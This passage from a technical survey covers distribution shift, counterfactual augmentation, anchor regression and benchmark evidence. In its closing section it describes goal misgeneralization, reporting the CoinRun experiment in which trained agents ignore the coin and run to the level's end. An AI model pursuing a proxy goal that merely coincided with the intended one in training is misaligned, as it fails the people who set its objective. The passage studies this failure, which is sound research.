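Feder and colleagues return to changing the attribute while keeping the label. They study a model that reads hospital notes and may learn the writing style of particular caregivers, who see different kinds of patients. Suppose one caregiver mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records their blood pressure. A language model asked to imitate that caregiver might invent blood pressure readings for other patients, which would change the medical content.

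To prevent this, they use auxiliary data such as medications and laboratory results. One version of their method gives a language model notes by the other caregiver about similar patients and asks it to rewrite the original in that style. The other version needs no generated text and works with numerical representations of the notes:

1. Take a patient's earlier note, written before the final caregiver took over.
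2. Find a similar patient who had the same first caregiver and whose final note came from the caregiver to be imitated.
3. Compute how that second patient's notes changed from the earlier one to the final one.
4. Add this change to the first patient's earlier note.

This assumes that a change of caregiver affects the notes of similar patients in the same way. The auxiliary data must also account for why patients see different caregivers. If sicker patients see a particular caregiver for reasons missing from the records, the counterfactual copies mix the caregiver's style with the patient's illness.

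When they trained on one hospital's data and tested on notes from elsewhere, the second version raised precision by more than seven percentage points and recall by more than eight. They tested the first version on restaurant reviews in which mentioning food correlated with the rating. Accuracy was 64% for ordinary training, 68% for reweighting and 75% for their method. Asking a language model for more examples without matching gave 62%, so additional generated text alone did not help.

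They also bound the error under the target distribution, and the bound includes the average distance between the generated texts and the true counterfactual ones. More training examples do not reduce this term. In simulations, however, their method beat reweighting under strong spurious correlations, even when the spurious features in the generated texts were moved only about a fifth of the way to their correct values.

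### Edits written by language models

Newer models have made editing much cheaper. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first finds two-word phrases that predict a label too well. For example, every hypothesis in SNLI containing "nobody is" contradicts its premise. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premise to change the label, leaving the hypothesis the same. The edited copies enter the dataset only if two language models both accept them, and "nobody is" then appears equally often with two different labels.

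Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small language model on 14,631 such pairs. Consistency is the share of test pairs in which the model gets both versions right.

| Training | Accuracy on the original test data | Consistency on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs and an equal amount of original data | 88.4% | 81.0% |

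Mixing in original data recovers most of the lost accuracy. The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because the same procedure produced the test pairs. Given what Joshi and He found, a model could do well on these edits and still fail on other kinds.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses edited pairs to find which cues a trained classifier relies on. A language model proposes possible cues as short programs, such as a test for the word "never", and statistical tests select those that predict a label. GPT-4o then removes the cue from real examples while preserving the label. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If removing the cue lowers the average predicted probability of its associated label, the classifier depends on the cue.

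Models did not always rely on the cues that correlated with labels in their data. Of ten cues that predicted labels in a language inference dataset, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on six. In a sentiment task, the classifier relied on none of the cues, and correcting for them did not help. Generating counterfactual copies for every correlated cue may therefore spend effort on shifts that the model already withstands.

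To correct the models, Ravuru and Srivastava balance the training data according to the confirmed cues and retrain only the last layer, without using the edited texts. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on a test built to expose word-overlap shortcuts. On toxic comments, it matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that the same method achieved with human group labels. The correction here required identifying the attribute that may shift, but not generating realistic copies for the whole training set.

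*CoBA* (2025) targets several biases at once instead of making minimal edits that flip the label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adapts counterfactual augmentation to models that score answers.

### Augmentation without a counterfactual generator

Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, create copies for regression problems by simple arithmetic. They sort the data into clusters of similar examples and treat the cluster label as the anchor in anchor regression. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of an example's cluster, its copy is

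$$\tilde x=\bar x+\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt\gamma},\qquad \tilde y=\bar y+\frac{y-\bar y}{\sqrt\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=4$ the augmented copy of an example lies halfway between the example and its cluster average, and at $\gamma=1/4$ it lies twice as far from the average as the original. The modeler chooses $\alpha$, and the method draws $\gamma$ at random between $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$ for each small batch of training data. Because the features and the target move together, a copy approximately follows the original relation between them if the clusters are small, even when that relation is nonlinear.

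These copies are not counterfactuals in the earlier sense, because the target changes and nobody specifies which attribute may shift. For a linear predictor and a fixed $\gamma$, training on them gives the same coefficients as anchor regression. Drawing $\gamma$ at random weakens the protection. If the draws are uniform and the cluster averages come from the full dataset, the result equals anchor regression with

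$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\alpha-1/\alpha}{2\ln\alpha}.$$

This is only 1.08 at $\alpha=2$, and a value of 1 corresponds to ordinary least squares. When one hospital's thermometers read a unit too high, anchor regression needed $\gamma=8$ to reach (0.75, 0.25). Even if the clusters matched the hospitals exactly, $\alpha$ would have to be about 67 to reach 8.

Schneider and colleagues report that their method matches or outperforms C-Mixup, which blends pairs of examples with similar targets, though the gain is marginal on some datasets. For moderate $\alpha$, the arithmetic suggests that protection against shifts between clusters explains little of any improvement in a linear model. In neural networks, the copies may help as other augmentation does, by filling the gaps between training examples.

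## Choosing how strong the shifts may be when the data do not settle it

Almost every method described so far has a setting that determines how strong a shift it protects against, such as the radius of a ball or the $\gamma$ of anchor regression. Data from a single distribution cannot determine this setting, and data from several environments only show how strong past shifts were. If future shifts go in a direction that never varied in training, knowing their strength may not be enough to determine the worst-case risk, because several causal models can fit the same data and imply different worst-case risks.

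### The price of protection

Suppose again that only the thermometers can change. Each row of the table gives the optimal predictor for one assumed shift strength and its risk at four actual strengths.

| Assumed strength | Coefficients | No shift | Strength 2 | Strength 10 | Strength 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 8.000 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 2.500 |
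| 10 | (0.92, 0.08) | 0.847 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 1.056 |
| Unlimited | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A small amount of protection adds little risk when nothing shifts. Planning for strength 2 instead of 0 raises the risk without a shift by 0.125 and lowers the risk at strength 10 by 1.75. Planning for 10 instead of 2 raises the risk without a shift by another 0.222 and lowers the risk at strength 10 by only 0.333.

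A modeler who can assign probabilities to the shift strengths can minimize the average risk instead of the worst-case risk. The risk is linear in the strength, so the average risk depends only on the mean strength. If there is a 10% chance of a shift of strength 10 and otherwise no shift, the mean strength is 1 and the best predictor is (0.67, 0.33).

A modeler who knows only that the shift strength lies between 0 and 10 could minimize the maximum regret, where regret is the excess over the best risk achievable at the actual strength. This gives the predictor (0.80, 0.20), whose risk is at most 0.18 above the best. The risk of the predictor tuned for strength 10 can be 0.35 above the best.

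### Domain knowledge

Sometimes the strength of the shifts is already documented. If the old thermometers had an error variance of 1 and the manufacturer specifies a variance of at most 3 for the new ones, then $m=2$.

For anchor regression, Bühlmann and Ćevid interpret $\gamma$ relative to past shifts, so that $\gamma=5$ covers shifts $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times as large as those in the data. When the anchor is continuous, Bühlmann suggests choosing a percentile of the risk across anchor values instead. By the Gaussian result of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the 99th percentile corresponds to $\gamma=6.63$. The percentile is taken over anchor values distributed as in training, so this choice protects against rare anchor values but not against a change in their distribution.

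In practice, knowing the size of the shift may not be enough to choose $\gamma$, because the best value can also depend on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* reports that making this penalty ten times stronger reduced the best $\gamma$ by a factor of about ten. The researchers knew of no explanation.

A single $\gamma$ also scales the set by the same factor in every direction. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of the data come from environments that shift the first feature by one unit, up or down, and the rest come from environments that shift the second feature by three units. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both features, so covering the rare shifts requires $\gamma=10$. The set then also includes three-unit shifts of the first feature,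 although that feature never shifted by more than one unit. Guarding against them makes predictions less accurate in the common environments.

Londschien's alternative replaces the average of the squared environment errors with their CVaR, the average over the worst fraction. When that fraction is one tenth, $\gamma=1$ covers every training shift and protects the first feature only up to one unit. The gain depends on the shifts being this uneven. For Gaussian shifts, the method is equivalent to anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$, but its estimates are noisier.

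### Leaving one environment out

A modeler with several environments can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each environment and each candidate strength. Suppose three hospitals have thermometers with added noise of variance 0, 1 and 2. The predictor for strength 1 has the lowest average error on the left-out hospitals. Bühlmann and Ćevid propose choosing by the error on the worst left-out hospital, which selects the predictor for strength 2. If the next hospital has strength 10, the risks of these two predictors are 1.67 and 1.25, compared with 0.92 for the predictor for strength 10.

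The intensive-care study had this problem with nine patient databases. When the researchers left out one of six fairly similar databases at a time, they usually selected a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4. They considered this reasonable for hospitals like those six but too small for the three most dissimilar databases, one of which came from a children's hospital in China. Selecting $\gamma$ by the error on the worst left-out database was not an easy fix, because some hospitals' patients are harder to predict with any model, so the largest error may not come from the largest shift.

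Labeled patients from the new hospital would help more. A model trained on fewer than 100 patients from the children's hospital predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, as well as the models trained on the other databases did.

Berarducci and colleagues choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation within the training environments. They hold out part of the data from both environments and select the $\gamma$ with the smallest penalty on the held-out part. This gave 9.2 in one simulated example and 1.9 in another. With unlimited data, the criterion would always select the largest $\gamma$, since the penalty is smallest at the end of the path. A moderate value therefore reflects how precisely the data determine that endpoint and is unrelated to the strength of future shifts.

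### Unlabeled test data

Features from the new population are often available before any outcomes. Kostin and colleagues point out that, in their model of additive shifts, the second-moment matrix of the test features is an upper bound on that of the shift. For thermometers with added noise of variance 10, using this matrix as the bound gives (0.93, 0.07), almost the same as the ideal (0.92, 0.08).

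This works only if the modeler knows which mechanism changed. Extra noise of variance 10 in the severity would raise the variance of the readings by the same amount, without changing the exposure or its covariance with the readings. With Gaussian noise, the unlabeled data have the same distribution in both cases, but the best predictor is (0.92, 0.08) in one and (0.08, 0.92) in the other.

### Radii for sampling error

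Work on Wasserstein balls often bases the radius on how far the training sample may lie from the population that produced it. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, requires the ball to contain the data-generating distribution with a chosen probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains that such a ball is a confidence region for the unknown distribution, and that a radius set by judgment lacks that guarantee. In Guo's experiments, however, calibrated balls did not automatically lead to better decisions, though they could improve reliability.

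A radius calibrated to sampling error contains no information about future interventions. Suppose the average thermometer reading has a standard error of 0.1 with 300 patients and 0.01 with 30,000. If new thermometers read one unit too high, the average moves by 10 standard errors in the first case and 100 in the second. More data shrink the ball but do not change the size of the shift. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) gives the condition for protection, which is that the test distribution lies inside the ball. Calibrating the radius to sampling error gives no reason to expect that this condition will hold after an intervention.

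### Directions that never varied in training

So far the modeler has known that the thermometer reading does not affect the severity. Suppose now that the modeler is unsure, for instance because a high reading might prompt a doctor to give a drug that makes the infection milder. If all the training data come from the unshifted distribution, the modeler cannot tell from them whether the reading affects the severity, because a hidden variable could make any effect of the reading compatible with the observed correlations.

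Kostin and colleagues study this situation in the model they use for additive shifts, where $X=A+\eta$ and $Y=b^{*\top}X+\xi$. If environment 0 has no shift, comparing it with environment $e$ gives

$$\mathbb E[X_eY_e]-\mathbb E[X_0Y_0]=\mathbb E[A_eA_e^\top]\,b^*.$$

The data therefore determine the causal coefficients $b^*$ only along directions in which some training environment shifted the features. In every other direction, a different correlation between the noise terms can offset a change in $b^*$, so the model still reproduces the means, variances and covariances of the training data.

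A given bound $M$ on the shifts then defines a different ambiguity set for each of these models. To be safe under all of them, Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk with a second supremum:

$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_{\mathrm{eq}}}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal P_\theta(M)}\ \mathbb E_Q\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big].$$

Here $\theta$ consists of the causal coefficients and the covariance of the noise, $\Theta_{\mathrm{eq}}$ contains every $\theta$ consistent with the training data, and $\mathcal P_\theta(M)$ is the set of distributions that $\theta$ generates under shifts bounded by $M$. (Partial transportability uses a similar double maximum for discrete variables.)

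Without a further assumption this risk can be infinite, so they require the vector $b^*$ to have length at most $C$. They also split the bound into $M=\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\gamma'RR^\top$, where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors in unseen directions. The worst-case robust risk is then

$$R_0(b)+\gamma\,(b^S-b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(b^S-b)+\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|R^\top b\|\big)^2.$$

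The vector $b^S$ is the part of $b^*$ that the data determine, and $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|b^S\|^2}$ is the greatest possible length of the rest. The first two terms are the same for every model in $\Theta_{\mathrm{eq}}$. The third comes from the worst model, whose undetermined part has length $C_{\ker}$ and points directly against the predictor.

As $\gamma$ grows, the minimizer moves towards the causal coefficients in seen directions, as in anchor regression. In unseen directions it moves towards zero, and it reaches exactly zero once $\gamma'$ is large enough. Kostin and colleagues describe this as abstaining from prediction in those directions.

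The calculation is short in the two-feature example with only unshifted training data. Suppose each unit of the reading might raise or lower the severity by up to $c$, and the readings may shift with strength $m$. With $b_1=1-b_2$ as before and $b_2\ge0$, the worst-case robust risk is

$$(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2+m(c+b_2)^2.$$

The minimizer is $b_2=(1-mc)/(2+m)$, or zero if that is negative. At $m=2$ this gives:

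| Largest possible effect of the reading, $c$ | Coefficients | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | (0.875, 0.125) | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1.50 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.00 |

The first row is the earlier solution for a known graph. At $c=0.5$ the predictor already does not use the thermometer reading. More uncertainty beyond that point does not change the predictor, but the guarantee keeps getting worse, because no choice of coefficients can remove an unknown effect of the reading on the severity.

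### Why existing methods fall short

Anchor regression and DRIG assume that test shifts go in the same directions as training shifts. Under this assumption, their worst-case risk can be computed even when $b^*$ is not fully determined, because the undetermined part does not affect it. Kostin and colleagues prove that both methods remain optimal in the limit of very small unseen shifts. For larger unseen shifts, the worst-case risk of both methods generally grows faster with $\gamma'$ than the best achievable risk, which grows at the rate $C_{\ker}^2$.

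These methods can even do worse than least squares. In the earlier example with two equally good thermometers, if only the first varied in training, DRIG with a large $\gamma$ drops it and raises the second one's coefficient from its least-squares value of 1/3 to 1/2. If the second thermometer then shifts and its effect on the severity could be as large as 1, the guaranteed risk rises by 2.25 per unit of strength for DRIG, 1.78 for least squares and 1 for a predictor that uses neither thermometer.

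Kostin and colleagues found a similar pattern in gene-expression data covering 622 genes in 162,751 single cells, some unperturbed and others with one gene suppressed. They predicted each of 28 target genes from the three genes most strongly related to it. Each training set combined 10,691 unperturbed cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been suppressed. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had one of the other two predictor genes suppressed instead. This gave 12 combinations of training and test data for each target gene.

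Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test data included no unseen shifts, but both did worse than least squares when there were any. The minimizer of the worst-case robust risk did better then, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger.

The researchers fixed the settings in advance, using $\gamma=50$ for all three robust methods and $C_{\ker}=1$ for the new one. They did not include ridge regression, which also shrinks coefficients towards zero, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from distinguishing seen from unseen directions and how much from shrinkage alone.

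### What this means for the choice of set

The data may not determine the effect of a shift described in causal terms. For example, "noisier thermometers, with added variance of at most 2" defines a precise set of distributions within one causal model, but if several models fit the data, it defines a different set in each.

A ball around the training distribution avoids this problem, because the training distribution, the distance and the radius determine its members. But this requires assuming a shape for the set of distributions. For example, the Wasserstein ball that moves the readings and holds the severity fixed in effect assumes $c=0$. With a budget of 0.4, it gives the predictor (0.75, 0.25) and a worst-case risk of 0.90. If a one-unit increase in the reading actually lowers the severity by one unit, noise of variance 2 in the readings raises that predictor's risk to 3.75.

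The causal formulation at least shows which data are missing. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the least favorable model to decide which experiment to run next. In the example, the experimenter would give some patients noisier thermometers. If their readings became more variable while the average product of reading and severity stayed the same, the equation above would give an effect of zero. For a modeler who had allowed for effects of up to 1, this finding would reduce the guaranteed risk at strength 2 from 3 to 0.75.

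## Testing the chosen set on real distribution shifts

Few modelers can run an experiment like that, so most can judge an ambiguity set only by how well its predictor performs in environments not used to choose the set. The published results are mixed. Methods with causally motivated sets have predicted better than least squares on gene-perturbation and intensive-care data, but none of those experiments tested an f-divergence or Wasserstein ball. On 16 tabular prediction tasks, predictors restricted to causal features did worse in new environments than predictors that used every feature.

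### What a fair test needs

The modeler should set aside whole environments for testing before choosing the method and the shift strength. If the environments are hospitals, holding out a random tenth of the patients from the training hospitals tests only for sampling error. The modeler should also tune the ordinary baseline as much as the robust method, because robust penalties often shrink coefficients, which can help even when the distribution doesn't shift.

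The test also requires a record of which mechanisms changed, because the modeler can't infer this from the losses alone. In the two-feature example, least squares has a lower loss than the causal predictor (0.75 versus 1) in a hospital whose thermometers have added noise of variance 1. It also has a lower loss (1.25 versus 4) in a hospital where the severity itself has added noise of variance 3. The thermometer shift was too weak for the causal predictor to have the lower loss, whereas the severity shift changed the mechanism that the intervention set holds fixed.

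Some environments are also harder for every predictor, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use relative regret in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Relative regret is the loss of the training-data predictor in the new environment, divided by the lowest loss that any predictor of the same class can reach there, minus 1. If the thermometers get noise of variance 2, least squares has a relative regret of 1.0/0.75 − 1, or 33%. If doctors instead start recording severity with an independent error of variance 1, the loss of least squares rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but its relative regret is zero because no predictor could have avoided the increase.

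### Gene perturbations and intensive care

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG, which amplifies the shifts in means and variances between training environments, on human retinal cells in which biologists had perturbed one gene at a time. Shen and colleagues used it to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained it on 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, with a different one of the ten genes perturbed in each environment. In one environment the perturbed gene is the target itself, which DRIG permits but causal invariance does not.

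The test environments had perturbations of genes outside the ten. Out of several hundred, the researchers picked the 50 where least squares fitted to the unperturbed cells did worst. DRIG's largest error over these 50 fell as $\gamma$ rose and leveled off once $\gamma$ passed about 5. Anchor regression generally did worse than DRIG, and group DRO did worse than both. This selection puts the least squares fit to the unperturbed cells at a disadvantage, but the fit to the pooled data, which played no part in the selection, also did worse than DRIG with larger values of $\gamma$.

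Their second test predicted the heart rate of intensive-care patients two to three days after admission. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than pooled least squares, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. With 67 patients and Gaussian errors, the standard error of a mean squared error is about 17% of its value, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

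Berarducci and colleagues used the same retinal cells and the same ten genes to test causal regularization, but kept all 417 environments they had not trained on. Their two training environments were the unperturbed cells and 1,120 cells with perturbations of four predictor genes.

| Training cells | $\gamma$ chosen by cross-validation | Test environments where least squares had the lower error |
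|---|---|---|
| 11,485 and 1,120 | 1.93 | 75% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.28 | 23% |

With the full sample, most differences were small, and causal regularization made its larger gains in a minority of environments. A minimax method can have higher risk in most environments and still be the better choice. Suppose three quarters of hospitals have unchanged thermometers and one quarter have added noise of variance 10. In the hospitals with unchanged thermometers, least squares has a risk of 0.5, compared with 0.625 for (0.75, 0.25). Across all hospitals, however, least squares has an average risk of 1.13, compared with 0.78 for (0.75, 0.25).

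With the full sample, their approximate classification put 121 of the 417 test environments inside the set for $\gamma=0$ and 77 more inside the set for $\gamma=1.93$. The bound on worst-case risk did not cover the remaining 219, more than half of the total. The small-sample comparison used unpenalized least squares as the baseline, and a tuned ridge regression might have closed part of the gap.

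They also used the light tunnel, a laboratory device of lamps, polarizers and sensors with a known causal graph. The target was the infrared reading of one sensor, which has five direct causes among 17 features. They fitted causal regularization and least squares to each of the 1,378 pairs of 53 environments and tested which features mattered. In the 857 pairs where cross-validation chose a positive $\gamma$, causal regularization found 3.19 of the five causes on average, compared with 3.23 for least squares. Causal regularization correctly excluded 68% of the other features, compared with 64% for least squares. The difference in exclusions is statistically significant by their test, but the test overstates the certainty because the pairs share environments and so are not independent.

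This experiment measures the recovery of causes, not prediction under shift. Also, none of the features is an effect of the target, so least squares could not err by relying on one.

Sola and colleagues ran their nonlinear version of DRIG on the retinal cells, where it generally had lower errors than ordinary neural networks and invariant risk minimization. Neither these experiments nor the gene-expression test of Kostin, Gnecco and Yang compares a structured set with an f-divergence or Wasserstein ball. The claim that structured sets outperform balls on real data therefore still rests on theory and simulations.

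### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used research on the subject to label features as causal, arguably causal or anti-causal (effects of the target). The arguably causal set contains the causal features, features whose influence on the target is plausible but uncertain, and features that may both influence the target and be influenced by it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set added body weight and diet, and high blood pressure was anti-causal.

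They trained about 42,000 models, chose among them by accuracy in the training domains, and tested them in new ones. On all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the best accuracy in both training and new domains, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and models using only the causal features came last. On 7 of the 16 tasks, the models using only causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

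On 7 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop on only one task, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common label. These results count against a possible defense of causal predictors, that they are less accurate but more stable.

On all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Invariant risk minimization, risk extrapolation and three related methods did not beat the best standard models trained on arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks with enough training domains. The standard models included DRO methods, so this is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between invariance methods and DRO. But they also included tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks, so the result doesn't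 isolate the performance of DRO over a ball of distributions.

To check whether mislabeled features affected their results, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. The only exceptions came from a task that predicts whether a student answers a question correctly. Accuracy in new domains improved when they left out the skill that the question tests, even though skill is clearly a cause, and they could not explain why.

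Results for balls on such data are also unremarkable. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) supplied 14 of the tasks. When predicting sepsis in new domains, its DRO method was 92.5% accurate, compared with 92.5% to 92.8% for tree ensembles and ordinary networks. For unemployment, the DRO method was 96.1% accurate and the others were 96.0% to 96.2% accurate.

### Which part of the distribution moved

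Liu and colleagues asked what kind of shift such data contain. An X-shift changes the distribution of the features, and a Y|X-shift changes the distribution of the target given the features. To separate them, they compare the two populations on feature values that are common in both. If $p$ and $q$ are the feature densities, the shared density is

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

A model's change in accuracy on this shared population is due to the Y|X-shift, and the rest is due to the X-shift.

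They trained 22 methods, with 200 settings each, on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. The last column gives the share of the variation in test accuracy across all these models that a linear regression on training accuracy explains.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X-shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
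| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 50% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

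The researchers created the last shift by resampling. In 87% of the 169 population pairs where accuracy dropped by more than 8 points, the Y|X-shift accounted for over half of the drop. When the Y|X-shift dominates, accuracy on the training population is a poor guide to accuracy after the shift.

No method was best on every shift, and the ranking changed from one shift to the next. Tree ensembles were competitive but lost accuracy, and the results of DRO methods varied widely with their settings. In a 2025 revision with 8 datasets, 172 pairs of populations and 45 methods, Liu and colleagues report that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Model class and tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

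A Y|X-shift can come from a changed effect of the target, a changed mechanism for the target, or a missing cause, so Y|X-shifts do not imply that the target's mechanism usually changes. For example, noisier thermometers cause a Y|X-shift, moving the best prediction from both features from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), but severity still arises in the same way. Causal invariance protects only against a changed effect of the target.

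### Why causal features lost

The shifts may have been too mild. In theory, the causal predictor is sure to do better only when shifts are strong. Nastl and Hardt confirmed this in simulations but did not measure how strong the shifts were in their 16 tasks. Liu and colleagues found low relative regret between demographic groups in five widely used benchmarks. One was the health survey used for the diabetes task, where the domains are also racial groups. Mild shifts therefore probably explain the result on that task, but nobody has checked the other tasks this way.

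Nastl and Hardt also suggest that the domains may be reweightings of one another, in which case the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but not if they also depend on the target, as they do when thermometers get noisier. The suggestion therefore requires pure X-shifts, and Liu and colleagues found that few large drops in accuracy came from these.

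Some shifts may have changed the target's mechanism. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examines the three tasks where models using only causal features did worst relative to models using all features. Many of the features whose relation to the target changed most were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labeled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race for predicting income. For many non-causal features, that relation barely changed. A model with all features could use these stable ones, much as the stable blanket keeps any effect of $Y$ that interventions cannot reach.

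Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden variables interfered, but they do not test which. These relations could instead have changed only because the causes became more correlated with each other, as in the example from Gu, Fang and colleagues. A plot with one value per feature can't rule this out.

They also simulated a target $y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r+\text{noise}$, where $s$ changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test. Suppose $\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r$ is independent of $x$, and both $\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r$ and the noise have variance 1. Then a predictor with all features has risk 1 before the change and 5 after it, while a predictor with only $x$ has risk 2 both times. This confirms that ignoring unstable features lowers test risk when their relation to the target reverses. However, they call $\mathbf r$ non-causal although it appears in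 the equation for $y$, so the shift changes the target's mechanism.

The most direct evidence is for missing causes, though it comes from a single case. Liu and colleagues suspected that the income model failed in Puerto Rico because it lacked a relevant feature. Adding English proficiency reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Nastl and Hardt's causal sets probably omitted many causes, since they included only 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. A predictor that lacks some of the causes does not use the target's full mechanism, so the invariance argument doesn't apply to it.

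### Reading the held-out losses

A modeler with labeled data from held-out environments can check a set as follows:

1. Fit predictors for a range of shift strengths, from none to unlimited, and note the worst-case risk that the chosen one promises.
2. Compute the loss of each predictor in each held-out environment.
3. Fit an ordinary predictor to part of each held-out environment and compute its loss on the rest. This estimates the lowest loss achievable there.

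Suppose the modeler chose a set with thermometer noise of variance up to 2, which gives (0.75, 0.25) and promises a risk of at most 0.75. Four new hospitals might look like this:

| What changed in the new hospital | No protection | Strength 2 (chosen) | Strength 10 | Unlimited | Fitted in that hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer noise of variance 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
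| Thermometer noise of variance 10 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Severity noise of variance 3 | 1.25 | 2.31 | 3.37 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Errors of variance 1 in recording severity | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.85 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The set is **too small** if the loss in the test hospital exceeds the guaranteed bound and predictors that protect against larger shifts do nearly as well as the one fitted in that hospital. Thermometer noise of variance 10 produces this pattern.

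The set looks **too large** when the loss is below the promised level and less protection would have lowered it further, as with thermometer noise of variance 0.5. The modeler should shrink the set only if this holds in every held-out environment and the feared shift occurred in some of them. If all the hospitals kept their old thermometers, any protection against new ones would look excessive.

**Wrong shape.** No strength gives a loss close to that of the predictor fitted in that hospital. With the new severity noise, the best column has a loss of 1.25, compared with an achievable 0.80. A Wasserstein ball that moves both features at equal cost fails in the same way when the thermometer noise has variance 10. Its best radius gives a risk of 1.55, compared with an achievable 0.92.

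In the hospital with recording errors, the loss is more than twice the guaranteed bound, but even a predictor fitted to that hospital's data does only slightly better. The outcomes there have become harder to predict, so choosing a different set of distributions would not help much.

When the set has the wrong shape, the modeler has to find out what changed. In the example, it is enough to check the variance of the part of severity that exposure does not explain, and the covariance of that part with the reading. Both are 1 in training. Noisier thermometers change neither, the new severity noise raises both to 4, and the recording errors raise only the variance, to 2.

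A modeler without a causal graph can still find the people for whom the relation changed. Liu and colleagues fit one model in each place, weight the data towards the shared population, and train a small decision tree to predict where the two models' predictions differ. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated women over 31 who work full time in fields such as management, finance and law. Collecting more data on that group, or adding a feature that explains the difference, may help more than increasing the radius.

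The held-out samples must be large enough to distinguish the predictors' losses. If the modeler compares two predictors patient by patient and the noise is Gaussian, the gap between 1.25 and 0.92 in the second row reaches two standard errors with about 50 patients, while the gap between 0.66 and 0.63 in the first row needs about 1,500. Once the modeler has changed the set in response to these losses, the four hospitals have become part of training, and the next check needs new hospitals.

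## Applying the method to agents that may learn the wrong goal

Under a distribution shift, an agent may keep the skills it learned in training but use them to pursue the wrong goal. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, cannot occur in a model that only predicts. It can happen when another goal coincided with the intended one throughout training. To prevent it, the ambiguity set has to include situations where the two goals differ, but a set built only from the training data may include none.

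### The CoinRun experiment

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts an agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, to increase the total reward it receives over a series of actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

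The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. At test time, the coin could be in any accessible place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

Touching the coin directly causes the reward. Reaching the right end predicts the reward in training only because the coin is always there. The coin's position is thus the spurious attribute, and moving the coin is an intervention that leaves the reward rule unchanged.

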